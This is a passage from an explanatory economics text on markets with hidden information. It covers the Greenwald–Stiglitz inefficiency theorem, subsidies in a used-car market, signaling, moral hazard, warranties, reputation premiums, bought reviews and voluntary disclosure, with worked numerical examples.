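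dR/dt = x − [x − (Π − B)] = Π − B.

The effect through z remains because the envelope theorem applies only to variables that someone has already set at the best level for themselves. Households choose their purchases and firms choose their output, but nobody chooses average quality. If there are no variables like z that nobody chooses, Π and B are both zero, as expected from the first welfare theorem. Otherwise, the market passes the test only when taxes leave z unchanged or when z's effects on profits and on households' costs cancel.

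The derivation assumes that households and firms take prices as given and do the best they can at those prices, since otherwise the envelope theorem would not apply. Markets must clear and profits must go to people within the economy, or the gains and losses from price changes would not cancel. Demand and supply must also respond smoothly to taxes, and an equilibrium must exist, which it may not in Rothschild and Stiglitz's market.

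The result also holds in large economies. In a market with a thousand times as many people, each person has about a thousandth of the effect on prices and average quality, but that effect reaches a thousand times as many others. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove in an appendix that the total effect does not shrink as the economy grows.

### Adverse selection and a subsidy that works

In a used-car market, z is the average quality of the cars on sale, θ. Higher quality raises the profits of firms that buy the cars and lowers what households must spend to be equally well off. The formula becomes

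dR/dt = (Σ ∂πᶠ/∂θ − Σ ∂Eʰ/∂θ) × dθ/dt,

and the part in parentheses is positive. Any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is therefore beneficial.

Greenwald and Stiglitz were surprised that the rule is so simple. Average quality rises because a tiny subsidy persuades some owners of better cars to sell. Their loss doesn't have to be weighed separately against the buyers' gain, because the owners already consider it when they decide whether to sell. An owner whom a tiny subsidy persuades was almost indifferent before, and so gives up almost nothing.

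The earlier market with qualities from 1 to 2 shows how this works. Buyers value a car at 1.2 times its quality, and without intervention the price is 1.5 and half the owners sell. Suppose that the government now adds a subsidy s to what the seller receives for each car. If sellers receive P in total, the cars on offer have an average quality of (1 + P)/2, and

P = 1.2 × (1 + P)/2 + s, so P = 1.5 + 2.5s.

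The seller's price rises by two and a half times the subsidy because unraveling now runs in reverse. A subsidy of 0.01 draws in slightly better cars, so buyers pay 0.006 more. That draws in better cars still, so buyers pay another 0.0036, and so on. Together with the subsidy, these increases raise the seller's price by 0.025. A subsidy of s raises average quality from 1.25 to 1.25 + 1.25s.

At the start, half a car changes hands per owner in the market, and buyers value each unit of quality at 1.2. One more unit of average quality would therefore be worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 to them. By the Greenwald–Stiglitz formula, the marginal gain from the subsidy is

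0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75.

Adding up the gains from trade directly gives the same answer. Each sale creates 0.2 times the car's quality, so the total gain per owner is

G = 0.1 × (P² − 1), and dG/ds = 0.2 × P × 2.5 = 0.75 at P = 1.5.

The gain comes from the owner who is indifferent between selling and keeping the car. That car has quality 1.5, so it is worth 1.5 to the owner and 1.8 to a buyer. The owner receives 1.5 for it, and the remaining 0.3 is spread across all buyers because the car raises average quality. Each unit of subsidy brings in 2.5 such cars per owner, so the gain per unit of subsidy is again 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75.

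| Subsidy | Sellers receive | Buyers pay | Owners who sell | Average quality | Total gains per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 50% | 1.250 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 1.625 | 1.575 | 62.5% | 1.313 | 0.164 |
| 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 75% | 1.375 | 0.206 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 100% | 1.500 | 0.300 |

These totals do not depend on who pays for the subsidy, which only moves money from one person to another.

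Once a tax or subsidy is in place, increasing it has a cost that was absent at the start. The full formula is

dR/dt = t · dx/dt + Π − B.

At a subsidy of 0.1, the next owner to sell values the car at 1.75, but buyers pay only 1.65. Raising the subsidy further brings in 2.5 such cars per unit of subsidy, at a cost of 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. The benefit from higher average quality is now 0.75 × 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.125, so the net gain is 0.875. In this market the benefit exceeds the cost until every car sells.

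In Greenwald and Stiglitz's example, drivers who are partly insured do not bear the full cost of their accidents. A small tax on alcohol helps by reducing accidents, but as the tax rises, drinkers give up more alcohol that they valued at more than it cost to produce. The best tax is the one at which the benefit of a slight further increase, through fewer accidents, equals the loss from reduced drinking.

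In the labor market, a small wage subsidy raises average quality if able workers respond more strongly to pay than less able workers do. A government could check this by testing a sample of the workforce, without learning each worker's ability.

Compensating people is harder if the government cannot tell who belongs to which group and must pay everyone the same lump sum. It then has to compensate groups by using taxes to change the prices of the goods they buy. Greenwald and Stiglitz argue that this is generally possible if there are more taxable goods than groups, because the government can use some taxes to keep each group as well off as before and still have at least one left to raise revenue.

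### Signaling and screening

A tax can also reduce the waste in signaling. Greenwald and Stiglitz suppose that bright students do sums in their heads and use fewer pencils than others. A tax on pencils then makes it more expensive for less able workers to imitate able ones.

In Spence's example, a year of schooling costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5, and the lowest standard that separates them is one year. Suppose a pencil tax adds 0.1 to the yearly cost for less able workers and 0.01 for able ones. A standard of 1/1.1, or about 0.91 years, is now enough to deter less able workers from meeting it. Able workers spend about 0.46 on schooling, including the tax, instead of 0.5, so they net 1.54 instead of 1.5. Less able workers don't go to school, so they still earn 1 and pay no tax. The government collects a little revenue without learning who is able, and nobody is worse off.

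Greenwald and Stiglitz's main signaling model is simpler. Workers either buy a signal or do not, and firms hire at random from each group. Suppose two workers with the signal produce 10 and 6, and two without it produce 4 and 2. Competing firms pay the averages, 8 and 3. The worker who produces 6 would spend up to 5 on the signal, even though it adds nothing to output. If a tax deters this worker from signaling, the averages in both groups rise, to 10 and 4, and the economy saves the cost of the signal. A tax that reduces signaling is therefore beneficial if ability is worth the same to firms in both groups. If ability is worth more in the jobs that go to workers with the signal, the tax's benefit also depends on how it affects the match between workers and jobs.

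### Moral hazard

For insurance, z is the average care that customers take. An insurer that cannot observe care must base its premium on the average, and each customer treats the premium as fixed. Suppose a fire extinguisher costs $30, is worth $25 to an insured household, and reduces the insurer's expected payout by $20. The household does not buy one, although the total benefit is $45. If a $6 subsidy is offered, the household buys it, and the insurer's $20 saving reaches all customers through lower premiums.

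In general, the gain from a small tax or subsidy equals the reduction in expected insurance payouts. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that governments should subsidize goods that prevent insured losses and tax those that cause them. Economists who studied insurance on its own had missed this because they held the prices of other goods fixed. But these taxes and subsidies would not help if insurers could observe everything their customers bought and set premiums accordingly.

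*Information and Economic Efficiency*, by Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz, later gave a more intuitive proof for the moral hazard case. It also explained that other papers reached the opposite conclusion because they made different assumptions.

### Incomplete markets

Some markets fail the test even when quality is not hidden, because people cannot insure against everything that may happen to them. Prices in each possible future then act as z. When people can insure fully, a small price change that moves a dollar from one person to another creates no overall gain. Without full insurance, it may create one by moving the dollar from someone who turned out lucky to someone who needs it more.

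Magill and Quinzii, in *Incomplete Markets*, illustrate this with an economy in which people save today without knowing how much they will be able to work tomorrow. Suppose that half will be able to supply one unit of labor and half three, and that they cannot insure against the difference. If everyone saves slightly less, capital becomes scarcer, which raises the return on savings and lowers the wage. If the wage falls by one cent per unit of labor, the average person loses two cents in wages, and everyone gains two cents on savings. People who can supply only one unit lose one cent in wages, so they end up a cent ahead, while people who can supply three units lose three cents and end up a cent behind.

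The price change therefore works like a small amount of insurance, which benefits everyone in advance because nobody yet knows which group they will be in. The direct effect of saving less is negligible, since people had already chosen the amount that suited them best. Nobody would make this change alone, because one person's saving has almost no effect on wages.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1985) proved the companion result for economies with incomplete asset markets. Their paper, *Existence, Regularity, and Constrained Suboptimality of Competitive Allocations When the Asset Market Is Incomplete*, appeared in a 1986 volume in honor of Arrow. Their planner redistributes existing financial assets and then lets people trade goods freely. In almost every economy of the kind they study, an arbitrarily small redistribution can make everyone better off once prices have adjusted.

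### What "generic" means

A result is generic, or true of "almost every" economy, if it holds for all economies of a class except special cases that a small change in the data would remove. The data in these models are numbers that describe people's tastes and what they own, so one can picture each economy as a point in a space of possible economies. Magill and Quinzii describe a generic property as one that an economy drawn at random from the class will have.

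Greenwald and Stiglitz argued informally that Π and B would rarely cancel. Bisin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2011), in *Markets and contracts*, gave a formal proof for adverse selection. Their planner taxes sales of contracts and pays everyone the same lump sum, without observing who trades what. The proof assumes that people differ enough in their preferences and in the quality of what they deliver, and that there are more contracts than people whose welfare the planner must protect. Under these and some technical conditions, taxes can fail to help only if the equilibrium satisfies more equations than it has unknowns. This can happen only by accident, and a slight change in people's preferences will undo it.

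The class of economies the proof covers matters. If buyers value cars at 1.4 times their quality instead of 1.2, every car with quality from 1 to 2 sells without a subsidy. A small subsidy cannot change average quality, so the market passes the test, and it would still pass if the numbers changed slightly. Bisin and colleagues' proof excludes such cases because it covers only equilibria in which people can adjust their trades in either direction.

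Akerlof's collapsed market, with qualities from 0 to 2, also passes the test even though it is inefficient. The marginal gain is zero when the subsidy starts from zero because no buyer yet has a car whose quality could improve. A subsidy of s still creates total gains of 2s² per owner, and at s = 0.5 every car sells. A market with a dR/dt of zero can therefore be inefficient, although a nonzero dR/dt does prove that a small intervention can help.

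## What the inefficiency theorem does and does not license

In the market with qualities from 1 to 2, a subsidy of 0.1 per car raises the total gains from trade from 0.125 to 0.206 per owner. Three quarters of owners then sell, so the subsidy costs 0.075 per owner. Charging buyers to fund it would leave them worse off, because they only break even on average, and a charge on sales would cancel the subsidy. The remaining option is to charge every owner, including those who keep their cars.

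### Who pays for the subsidy

If every owner pays 0.075, those who would have sold anyway receive 0.25 more for their cars and end up 0.175 ahead. Owners of cars better than 1.75 still keep them, so they pay the charge and get nothing in return. Some of the new sellers also lose. For example, the owner of a car of quality 1.7 receives 1.75 and pays 0.075, which leaves 1.675, less than the car was worth to them. In all, 32.5% of owners are worse off. Total gains exceed total losses, but this is not a Pareto improvement unless the winners compensate the losers, and a government that cannot see quality does not know who the losers are.

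No other plan avoids this problem if the government can act only in the used-car market. A graduate textbook by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green proves the general result for a labor market, and Julius reproduces the proof. Applied to cars, it runs as follows. The government buys the cars at a single price, passes them on to buyers for what they are worth on average, and pays a sum b to every owner who keeps a car. If b is negative, it is a charge. For all cars up to quality c to be sold, the price must be c + b, so that the owner of the best car sold is indifferent. A share c − 1 of owners then sell, and their cars are worth 0.6(1 + c) to buyers on average. If the government breaks even,

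b = (c − 1)(0.6 − 0.4c).

| Best car sold | Sellers receive | Keepers receive | Who is worse off than in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.275 | 0.025 | Owners of cars below 1.475 |
| 1.50 | 1.500 | 0 | Nobody (this is the market outcome) |
| 1.75 | 1.675 | −0.075 | Owners of cars above 1.675 |
| 2.00 | 1.800 | – | Owners of cars above 1.8 |

The market outcome achieves only 42% of the possible gain, but it is constrained Pareto efficient because more trade would hurt owners of the best cars and less would hurt owners of the worst. When a market has several equilibria, the textbook result applies only to the one with the highest wage. Workers prefer that one and firms break even in all of them, so a government can improve on the others.

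This does not contradict Greenwald and Stiglitz's theorem, because their basic calculation lets the government set a separate lump sum for each household. Such a government could charge the owners who gained and repay those who lost. Greenwald and Stiglitz argued that even a government that must pay everyone the same lump sum can usually compensate people through the prices of other goods, provided there are more taxable goods than classes of consumer.

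An invented example shows how another market can help. Suppose that people with better cars also drink more wine, so that the owner of a car of quality x buys x − 1 cases whether or not they sell the car. Alongside the car subsidy, the government subsidizes wine by 0.32 a case and charges every owner 0.16 to pay for it. The owner of the worst car buys no wine, so the charge reduces their 0.175 gain from the car subsidy to 0.015. The owner of a car of quality 1.75 saves 0.24 on wine and pays 0.16, which leaves 0.08, slightly more than the 0.075 they are charged for the car subsidy. Every owner gains, although the government never learns the quality of anyone's car.

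The example assumes that people buy no more wine when it is cheaper. If they bought more, the subsidy would waste some money, which could erase the smallest gain of only 0.005. The rule about counting goods and classes gives no guarantee here, because a continuous range of qualities creates an unlimited number of classes. The plan works because wine purchases happen to follow car quality closely. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledged that a government needs much more information to compensate people through taxes on goods. They also noted that this problem disappears in their moral hazard model, where all households are alike. Intervention is therefore easier to justify for hidden actions than for hidden types.

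### What private contracts can control

Whether a market is constrained efficient also depends on how much of people's behavior contracts can control. *General Competitive Analysis in an Economy with Private Information* (Prescott and Townsend, 1984) studies households whose needs change in ways that only they can see. Households buy contracts in advance that specify what they will receive once they report their needs, and the market offers only contracts that give them no reason to lie. Prescott and Townsend proved that a competitive equilibrium in these contracts is Pareto efficient among all allocations that give households no reason to lie.

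Some of the contracts include lotteries. Suppose everyone starts with 10 units of a good. Half the people will turn out to dislike risk, with the square-root preferences of the insurance example, and the other half will value every unit equally. If the best plan is to give the first group 6 units each and the second group 14, everyone will claim to be in the second. The contract can instead offer the second group a one-in-four chance of 56 units. People who don't mind risk value this as much as a certain 14, while the others prefer a certain 6. Prescott and Townsend point out that a first-come, first-served queue could serve as the lottery. The arrangement is efficient, although an observer who saw customers leave empty-handed might think the price was too low.

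The result requires that people cannot undo their contracts by trading with one another afterwards. It also does not cover people who know more about their future risks than the other party when they sign, as insurance customers do in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model. In a companion paper, Prescott and Townsend saw "fundamental problems for the operation of competitive markets" when there is adverse selection.

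*Efficient Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection* (Bisin and Gottardi, 2006) traced these problems to an externality. When low-risk customers buy more cover at their low rate, high-risk customers have more reason to pose as low risks, but no low-risk customer takes this into account. In the paper's price-taking version of the insurance market, the equilibrium always exists and is the separating pair of contracts, but it is inefficient when high risks are few. In the earlier example with 10% high risks, both groups prefer Miyazaki's subsidized menu to the separating pair.

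Bisin and Gottardi's remedy resembles a market for pollution permits. An insurer that wants to sell at the low-risk rate must buy the right to do so from people who choose the high-risk market. Low-risk customers bear the cost, and the payment makes high-risk customers less eager to imitate them. In the example, each low-risk customer pays about $1.25 and each high-risk customer receives about $11. With such rights, every competitive equilibrium is efficient given the hidden information. But a regulator has to create the rights and stop insurers from selling without them, so the remedy is still intervention.

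Whether the original market is efficient depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Bisin and Gottardi show that the separating pair is efficient among arrangements in which neither group subsidizes the other. If the comparison includes arrangements with such subsidies, the market is inefficient, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about its efficiency because they allow different alternatives.

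*A Market-Based Solution for Fire Sales and Other Pecuniary Externalities* (Kilenthong and Townsend, 2021) extends the idea of tradable rights to prices. In a fire sale, people who need cash sell assets at the same time and drive down the price for one another. Kilenthong and Townsend propose that traders choose in advance among separate exchanges, each with a specified future price. Traders pay or receive a fee that depends on how much their trades would push on that price. Kilenthong and Townsend argue that a government then does not need to work out the right tax, because the fee serves the same purpose. The proposal requires that the exchanges can keep traders from dealing elsewhere.

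All these remedies require someone to observe who trades what. Bisin and colleagues considered this unsatisfactory for large, anonymous markets, so they studied the opposite case, in which nobody can observe individual trades, and proved that taxes can generally help there. The efficiency and inefficiency results are therefore compatible, and which applies to a real market depends on what contracts can enforce there. For example, an insurer can refuse to pay a customer who holds a second policy, but a used-car buyer cannot control what the seller does in other markets.

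For insurance, Greenwald and Stiglitz reduced the choice to the practical question of whether insurers can monitor what each customer consumes or whether the government can more easily influence total consumption through taxes. An insurer that wanted its customers to drink less would have to watch each of them, while a government can tax every bottle without knowing who drinks it. The government's advantage is its power to tax sales between other people, which requires no better information about any individual.

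However, a market may be efficient even if contracts don't control everything. Acemoglu and Simsek (2010), in *Moral Hazard and Efficiency in General Equilibrium with Anonymous Trading*, modeled employers who cannot see how hard people work. These employers can see how much a worker spends on a broad group of goods, such as vacations, but not which goods within the group the worker buys. If effort does not affect how people choose among the goods within a group, the equilibrium is efficient, and even a planner who saw every purchase could not improve on it. Greenwald and Stiglitz's reasoning suggests taxing televisions if people enjoy them more when they are slacking off, but the tax might be a mistake because employers who require people to come to the office already limit how much they watch during working hours.

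Acemoglu and Simsek add that most applied models assume preferences that meet their condition. Economists often choose such preferences to make models easier to solve, so their being common in models is weak evidence about real people. The result also covers only hidden effort, not hidden quality.

### Whether a government would do better

In 1969 Harold Demsetz objected that critics compare real markets with an ideal. Greenwald and Stiglitz partly agreed. They considered putting "imperfect economies" in their title but decided against it, because information is as real a cost as any other, and nobody calls an economy imperfect for needing inputs. But many economists had concluded, without proof, that a competitive market does as well as possible once the cost of information is counted, and Greenwald and Stiglitz disputed this. Their theorem refutes it. Demsetz also wanted markets compared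 with governments as they actually behave, and the model contains no such government.

A real government may not know whether to tax or subsidize. A wage subsidy lowers the average ability of job applicants if less able workers respond to it more strongly than able ones. Where cautious, low-risk people are the keenest buyers of insurance, as some were in long-term care, subsidizing cover can draw in customers who cost more to insure than the cover is worth to them. In the car market, wrongly choosing a tax of 0.1 instead of a subsidy would cut the share of owners who sell from 50% to 25%, and the total gains from 0.125 to 0.056.

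Greenwald and Stiglitz conceded that their simple rules come from models with one distortion at a time. With several distortions, the government would need to know how a tax on each good affects demand for all the others, and it seldom does. They argued that one effect is sometimes large enough to decide the policy. For instance, they thought a government judging an alcohol tax mainly needed to know its net effect on accidents. This is reasonable for alcohol, but it limits the theorem's practical use to cases where someone can measure the main effect.

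Governments may also lack the incentive to choose well. Owners of the worst cars gain most from a used-car subsidy, and they would want one funded from general taxation even in a market where every car already sells and the subsidy achieves nothing. Those who know most about quality often stand to gain or lose from the rules. Hayne Leland's 1979 model of minimum quality standards, which Julius reviews, suggests that a profession that sets its own standards is more likely to set them too high than too low.

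Greenwald and Stiglitz said in a footnote that they ignored the political process, and that critics might therefore deny they had shown a real improvement to be possible. They did not rebut this objection. It is sound, but it does not restore the presumption that the market outcome is efficient. Someone who opposes a particular subsidy on these grounds has to show that the government would handle it badly, and the evidence for that will vary by country and by subsidy.

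Private parties can sometimes capture the gain from correcting an externality themselves. Greenwald and Stiglitz cite work by Avishay Braverman and Stiglitz on sharecropping, where a tenant's loan terms affect how hard he works. A landlord who also lends to his tenants can take this effect into account, so combining tenancy and lending removes much of the externality. In the used-car market, however, the benefit of one more good car is spread across all the buyers, and no single firm can collect it.

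### How large the gains are

A generic result shows how many economies could do better, but not how much better. If the government can set a separate lump sum for each household, the invented car market and an insurance market like the one at Alcoa both fail the test for constrained efficiency. Yet full trade would more than double the gains in the car market, while the estimated loss at Alcoa was about 3% of the possible gain.

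Acemoglu and Simsek made this point formally for moral hazard. They proved that the equilibrium is nearly efficient when effort only slightly affects how people choose among the goods within a group. An economy can therefore belong to the class that almost always fails the test and still lose very little. Greenwald and Stiglitz, by contrast, suggested that small inefficiencies such as queues, job searches, signaling and shops running out of stock might add up to a large one, but they gave no estimate.

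The cost of raising money also matters, because the theorem assumes that the lump sums are free to collect. In the car market, a subsidy of 0.1 produces a gain of 0.081 per owner for an outlay of 0.075, so it would do net harm only if collecting the money wasted more than the amount raised. At Alcoa, the estimated cost of raising taxes for the efficient subsidy was greater than the gain.

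## Warranties and reputation

Sellers and buyers can solve some problems of hidden quality themselves if quality becomes clear after the sale. A seller can promise to pay when a product fails, and buyers can stop buying from anyone who cheats them. Akerlof listed guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality.

### Why a warranty costs a bad seller more

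An example with invented figures shows how a warranty favors good products. When a washing machine fails, its owner loses $400. A good machine costs $250 to make and fails 5% of the time, while a bad one costs $200 and fails 30% of the time. Including the expected cost of failure, the good machine is cheaper, at $270 compared with $320. But buyers who can't tell the machines apart won't pay $250 for one that may be bad, so only bad machines sell, at $200.

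If makers offer warranties, competition pushes each price down to the cost of production plus the expected payout:

| Warranty pays | Price of a good machine | Price of a bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $200 |
| $100 | $255 | $230 |
| $200 | $260 | $260 |
| $400 | $270 | $320 |

Under full warranty cover, good machines drive bad ones out of the market, and buyers only have to compare prices. Wehrt (1998), in *Warranties*, describes this case and notes that the result depends on costs. If a good machine cost $350 to make, bad machines would drive out good ones even under full cover. That would be the efficient outcome, because the extra reliability would cost more than it saved.

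Warranties can also sort buyers. A household that loses only $100 when its machine fails will choose a bad machine with $100 of cover for $230, while a hotel that loses $400 will choose a good one with full cover for $270. Better machines then come with larger warranties. Spence found the same pattern in a 1977 model, but buyers in that model need to know how warranties relate to quality.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) reached a different result for a single seller whose customers have no experience of the product. Suppose a machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer if it works and $600 if it fails. With full cover, which pays $400 after a failure, the buyer will pay $1,000 whatever the machine's quality. If the seller instead offers $100 of cover and charges $960, he gives up $40 but pays $300 less after a failure. He gains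 only if the machine fails more than about 13% of the time. A buyer who works this out will refuse the offer, because he will expect to lose more from the reduced cover than he saves on the price.

Grossman concluded that sellers of good and bad machines would both offer full warranties. Buyers then cannot judge a machine's quality from its warranty, but they no longer need to know it. Sellers still profit from quality, because a full warranty costs them $20 on a good machine and $120 on a bad one.

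### Why cover stays partial

Real warranties cover much less. Wehrt observed that most lasted about a year, although many durable goods last more than ten years. One reason is that the owner's care also affects whether a product fails, and Grossman's model assumes that it does not.

Suppose a better seal costs the washing machine's maker $12 and lowers the chance of failure by four percentage points, which saves $16 on average. Cleaning the filter takes the owner $10 worth of effort and lowers the chance by five points, which saves $20. Both are worth doing. But the maker will fit the seal only if the warranty pays at least $300, and the owner will clean the filter only if it pays no more than $200, so no warranty achieves both. Wehrt shows that when both sides can vary their care by degrees, the best contract is usually a partial warranty that gives each of them some incentive. Makers also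 exclude rough use and cancel the cover if the owner opens the product, but often give longer cover to parts that the owner cannot reach.

A warranty also needs an event that both sides can verify. Grossman points out that it is easy to establish whether a car has broken down but hard to establish how well the maker built it. Even for breakdowns, going to court may cost more than the repair. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) examines what happens when some buyers do not claim. If only half the owners of failed washing machines claimed, full cover would cost the good maker $10 and the bad one $60. Both machines would then sell for $260, and the good maker would lose its advantage.

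A seller may also go out of business before its products fail. A firm that expects to close within a year can promise ten years of cover at little extra cost, so a long warranty from an unknown firm is weak evidence of quality.

Buyers can also misjudge what a warranty is worth. If they believe that a machine fails 10% of the time when the true rate is 30%, they value full cover at about $40, although it costs the maker $120, and they may prefer a cheaper machine without it. Other buyers overlook the exclusions. *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* argues that buyers who do not understand the fine print of a guarantee overestimate the product's quality, and that firms can profit from this.

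Grossman was still surprised that warranties were not more common. He doubted that careless buyers fully explained this, because insurers cover many of the same risks. For example, people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm.

### The premium that keeps a seller honest

Reputation can keep sellers honest without a court. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the prospect of future sales is enough to do this. They assumed that once a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers hear of it and never buy from that firm again, and that managers place no value on honesty itself.

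Let s be what a seller saves by secretly supplying low quality, and let r be the interest rate from one sale to the next. The premium, m, is the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of high quality. An honest seller earns m on this sale and on every later one. Today, the later premiums are worth

m/(1 + r) + m/(1 + r)² + … = m/r.

A seller who cheats earns m + s now and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays if

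m/r ≥ s, or m ≥ rs.

If cheating saves a seller 2 and the interest rate is 5% per sale, the premium must be at least 0.1 to deter cheating. At the competitive price, which only covers costs, the premium is zero and every seller cheats, even though all buyers will find out. Buyers who understand this will not believe a promise of high quality at that price. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that buyers pay to get what the seller promised.

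The interest rate per sale depends on how often people buy. At 5% a year, if cheating saves a seller 2, the premium needed to keep the seller honest is about 0.002 for a weekly purchase, but 1.26 for something people buy every ten years. The premium must also be higher if a cheating seller can increase sales before buyers find out. At an interest rate of 5% per sale, a seller who could double sales while cheating would need a premium of about 0.21 to stay honest. If cheating multiplied sales by 21, no premium would be enough.

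A permanent premium should attract new firms, but they cannot win customers with a lower price, because buyers would take it as a sign of low quality. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms instead compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit the shop. They keep spending until the profit is used up. Advertising can therefore be evidence of quality even if it gives no facts about the product, because it shows that the firm has something to lose.

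In Wehrt's model, newcomers instead take a loss on their first sale. They have no reputation, so they must first sell high quality at the price of low quality. In the example, a newcomer loses 2 on the first sale and then earns 0.1 on each later one, and these later earnings are together worth exactly 2. In *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, Rasmusen (1989) considered it still unsettled how entry uses up the profit and whether the model has many equilibria.

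### Last sales, new names and slow discovery

If everyone knows which sale will be the last, the seller has no incentive to maintain quality. He has no future sales to lose, so he will cheat on the last one, and buyers will pay only for low quality. He then has nothing to lose by cheating on the sale before it, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. Klein and Leffler note that reputation can survive if nobody knows which sale will be the last, but the premium must be higher. In the example, if each sale has a 10% chance of being the last, the premium must rise from 0.1 to 0.33.

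Letting sellers change their names at little cost has a similar effect. Klein and Leffler assume that a seller who cheats cannot return to the industry under a new name. If he can, he loses only what it costs to build another reputation, so buyers have to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. In the example, starting again must cost at least 2 to deter cheating.

Buyers may also fail to notice poor quality. If they discover cheating with probability d, the condition becomes

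m ≥ rs/d.

When buyers discover one case in ten, the required premium rises from 0.1 to 1. As d approaches zero, it grows without limit.

### An established name on eBay

On eBay, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and strangers can see these ratings. Comparing prices between sellers with good and bad records can be misleading, because experienced sellers may also write better listings or have better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by working with a postcard dealer who had over 2,000 net positive ratings. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities.

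Across 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when he used the established name, though the 95% confidence interval just included zero. Some of the difference may come from customers who already knew him. People who had previously left him feedback accounted for 24% of the bidder–lot combinations under his established name and 11% under the new ones.

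In a second experiment with 35 pairs, one or two complaints made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. Resnick and colleagues suspected that most buyers looked only at the net score, which eBay displayed with each item, and did not open the detailed record. This fits Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu's finding that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

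The experiment does not show whether an 8% premium is enough to keep sellers honest. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that cheats one buyer loses all its future sales, but an eBay seller with 2,000 good ratings may lose very little from a single bad rating. Resnick and colleagues did not know how much a seller could gain by cheating, or how often a seller could cheat before buyers lost trust.

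### Why watermelon sellers did not build reputations

Reputation may fail to develop even where buyers and sellers meet every week. In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2024) studied fruit stalls in Shijiazhuang, China, where sellers offered all their watermelons in one pile at one price. Of 300 melons from 30 stalls, 27% were sweet and 30% tasted plain. Sellers could pick out the sweeter ones with some success, but customers could not. Households said they would pay 28% more on average for better melons, yet no seller was known for selling them.

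Bai recruited 60 sellers in 60 markets, who agreed to sell a premium pile and an ordinary pile of watermelons for two weeks. A random third got stickers saying "premium watermelon", another third had the same words laser-cut into the rind, and the rest had no label. The sellers chose which melons to label. Labeling was free for them, but customers did not know it was free.

Sellers without labels soon returned to a single pile. Those with stickers mostly kept two piles, but their premium melons were not measurably sweeter than the market average, and their profits did not rise. Sellers with laser labels offered sweeter melons and earned 30 to 40% more than those without labels. Bai also paid half the sellers in each group a bonus for sweet premium melons during the first six weeks. After the bonus ended, sellers with laser labels maintained their quality, but quality seemed to fall among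 those with stickers.

According to Bai, customers distrusted stickers because anyone can print them, so a seller who began to offer good melons under a sticker would have to wait a long time for the premium. In an earlier survey, 78% of consumers said they trusted the laser mark more because it was expensive and hard for a low-quality seller to forge. The mark made customers willing to try the melons, and those who had good experiences came back. In the sticker markets, past satisfaction had no detectable effect on later purchases.

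The improvement did not last, and a year later none of the 57 sellers Bai could trace still sorted melons by quality. A laser machine cost about $8,000, and a single stall would need almost 12 years to earn that back. Customers may also have credited a supplier's brand, rather than the stall, for the sweeter melons. Bai concluded that a larger firm higher up the supply chain was better placed to invest in laser labels.

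### Bought and machine-written reviews

Online ratings spread information quickly, but sellers can buy them. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Typically, the reviewer bought the product, posted five stars and received a refund. Ratings and sales rose for a time. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but took more than 100 days on average.

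After sellers stopped buying fake reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. The researchers concluded that the buyers were mostly sellers of low-quality products. Fake reviews would do less harm if sellers used them to get good new products noticed, much as they might use advertising.

Language models have made review text almost free to produce. In *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"* (2025), Weiyao Meng and colleagues asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, and language models did no better. Meng and colleagues therefore argue that review sites need to verify purchases. Verification would make fake reviews more expensive, but it would not stop the refund scheme on Amazon, where the reviewers bought the product.

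### Where neither remedy works

With a credence good, even an honest reviewer may praise a bad seller, such as a mechanic who replaces an engine unnecessarily. The mechanic can also safely guarantee the car for a year. The guarantee may even cost him less than it would cost an honest mechanic, because a new engine is less likely to fail than an old one.

Buyers of organic food have even less evidence of quality, because nothing happens after the sale that would trigger a warranty or a complaint. Klein and Leffler limited their model to qualities that buyers discover through use. If buyers never discover cheating, a seller who cheats earns the premium and saves money by cutting quality on every sale, so no premium is high enough to make honesty more profitable. Buyers of such goods need someone else to check the product or the work itself.

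## Certification, auditing and voluntary disclosure

Warranties and reputation depend on buyers learning about quality after the sale. Some sellers can instead prove quality before the sale, for example with a laboratory report, or pay an outsider to check the product. Such evidence is harder to fake than a sales pitch, but the seller can usually choose whether to show it.

### Why silence counts as bad news

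In 1981 Grossman, in his paper on warranties, and Paul Milgrom independently argued that this choice matters less than it seems. Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, that buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth, and that every seller can prove quality for free. If no seller offered proof, buyers would pay 0.5 for every good, so sellers of anything better than 0.5 would offer it. The remaining goods would be worth 0.25 on average, so sellers of anything better than 0.25 would do the same. Each round halves the range of quality left unproven. In the end only the worst seller has no reason to offer proof, and buyers can infer his quality from his silence.

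This is also unraveling, but the best sellers leave the silent group by disclosing their quality, rather than leaving the market as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's model, and their goods sell at a price that reflects that quality. Hotz and Xiao note that, by this argument, concern about poorly informed consumers seems misplaced.

### Why many sellers stay silent anyway

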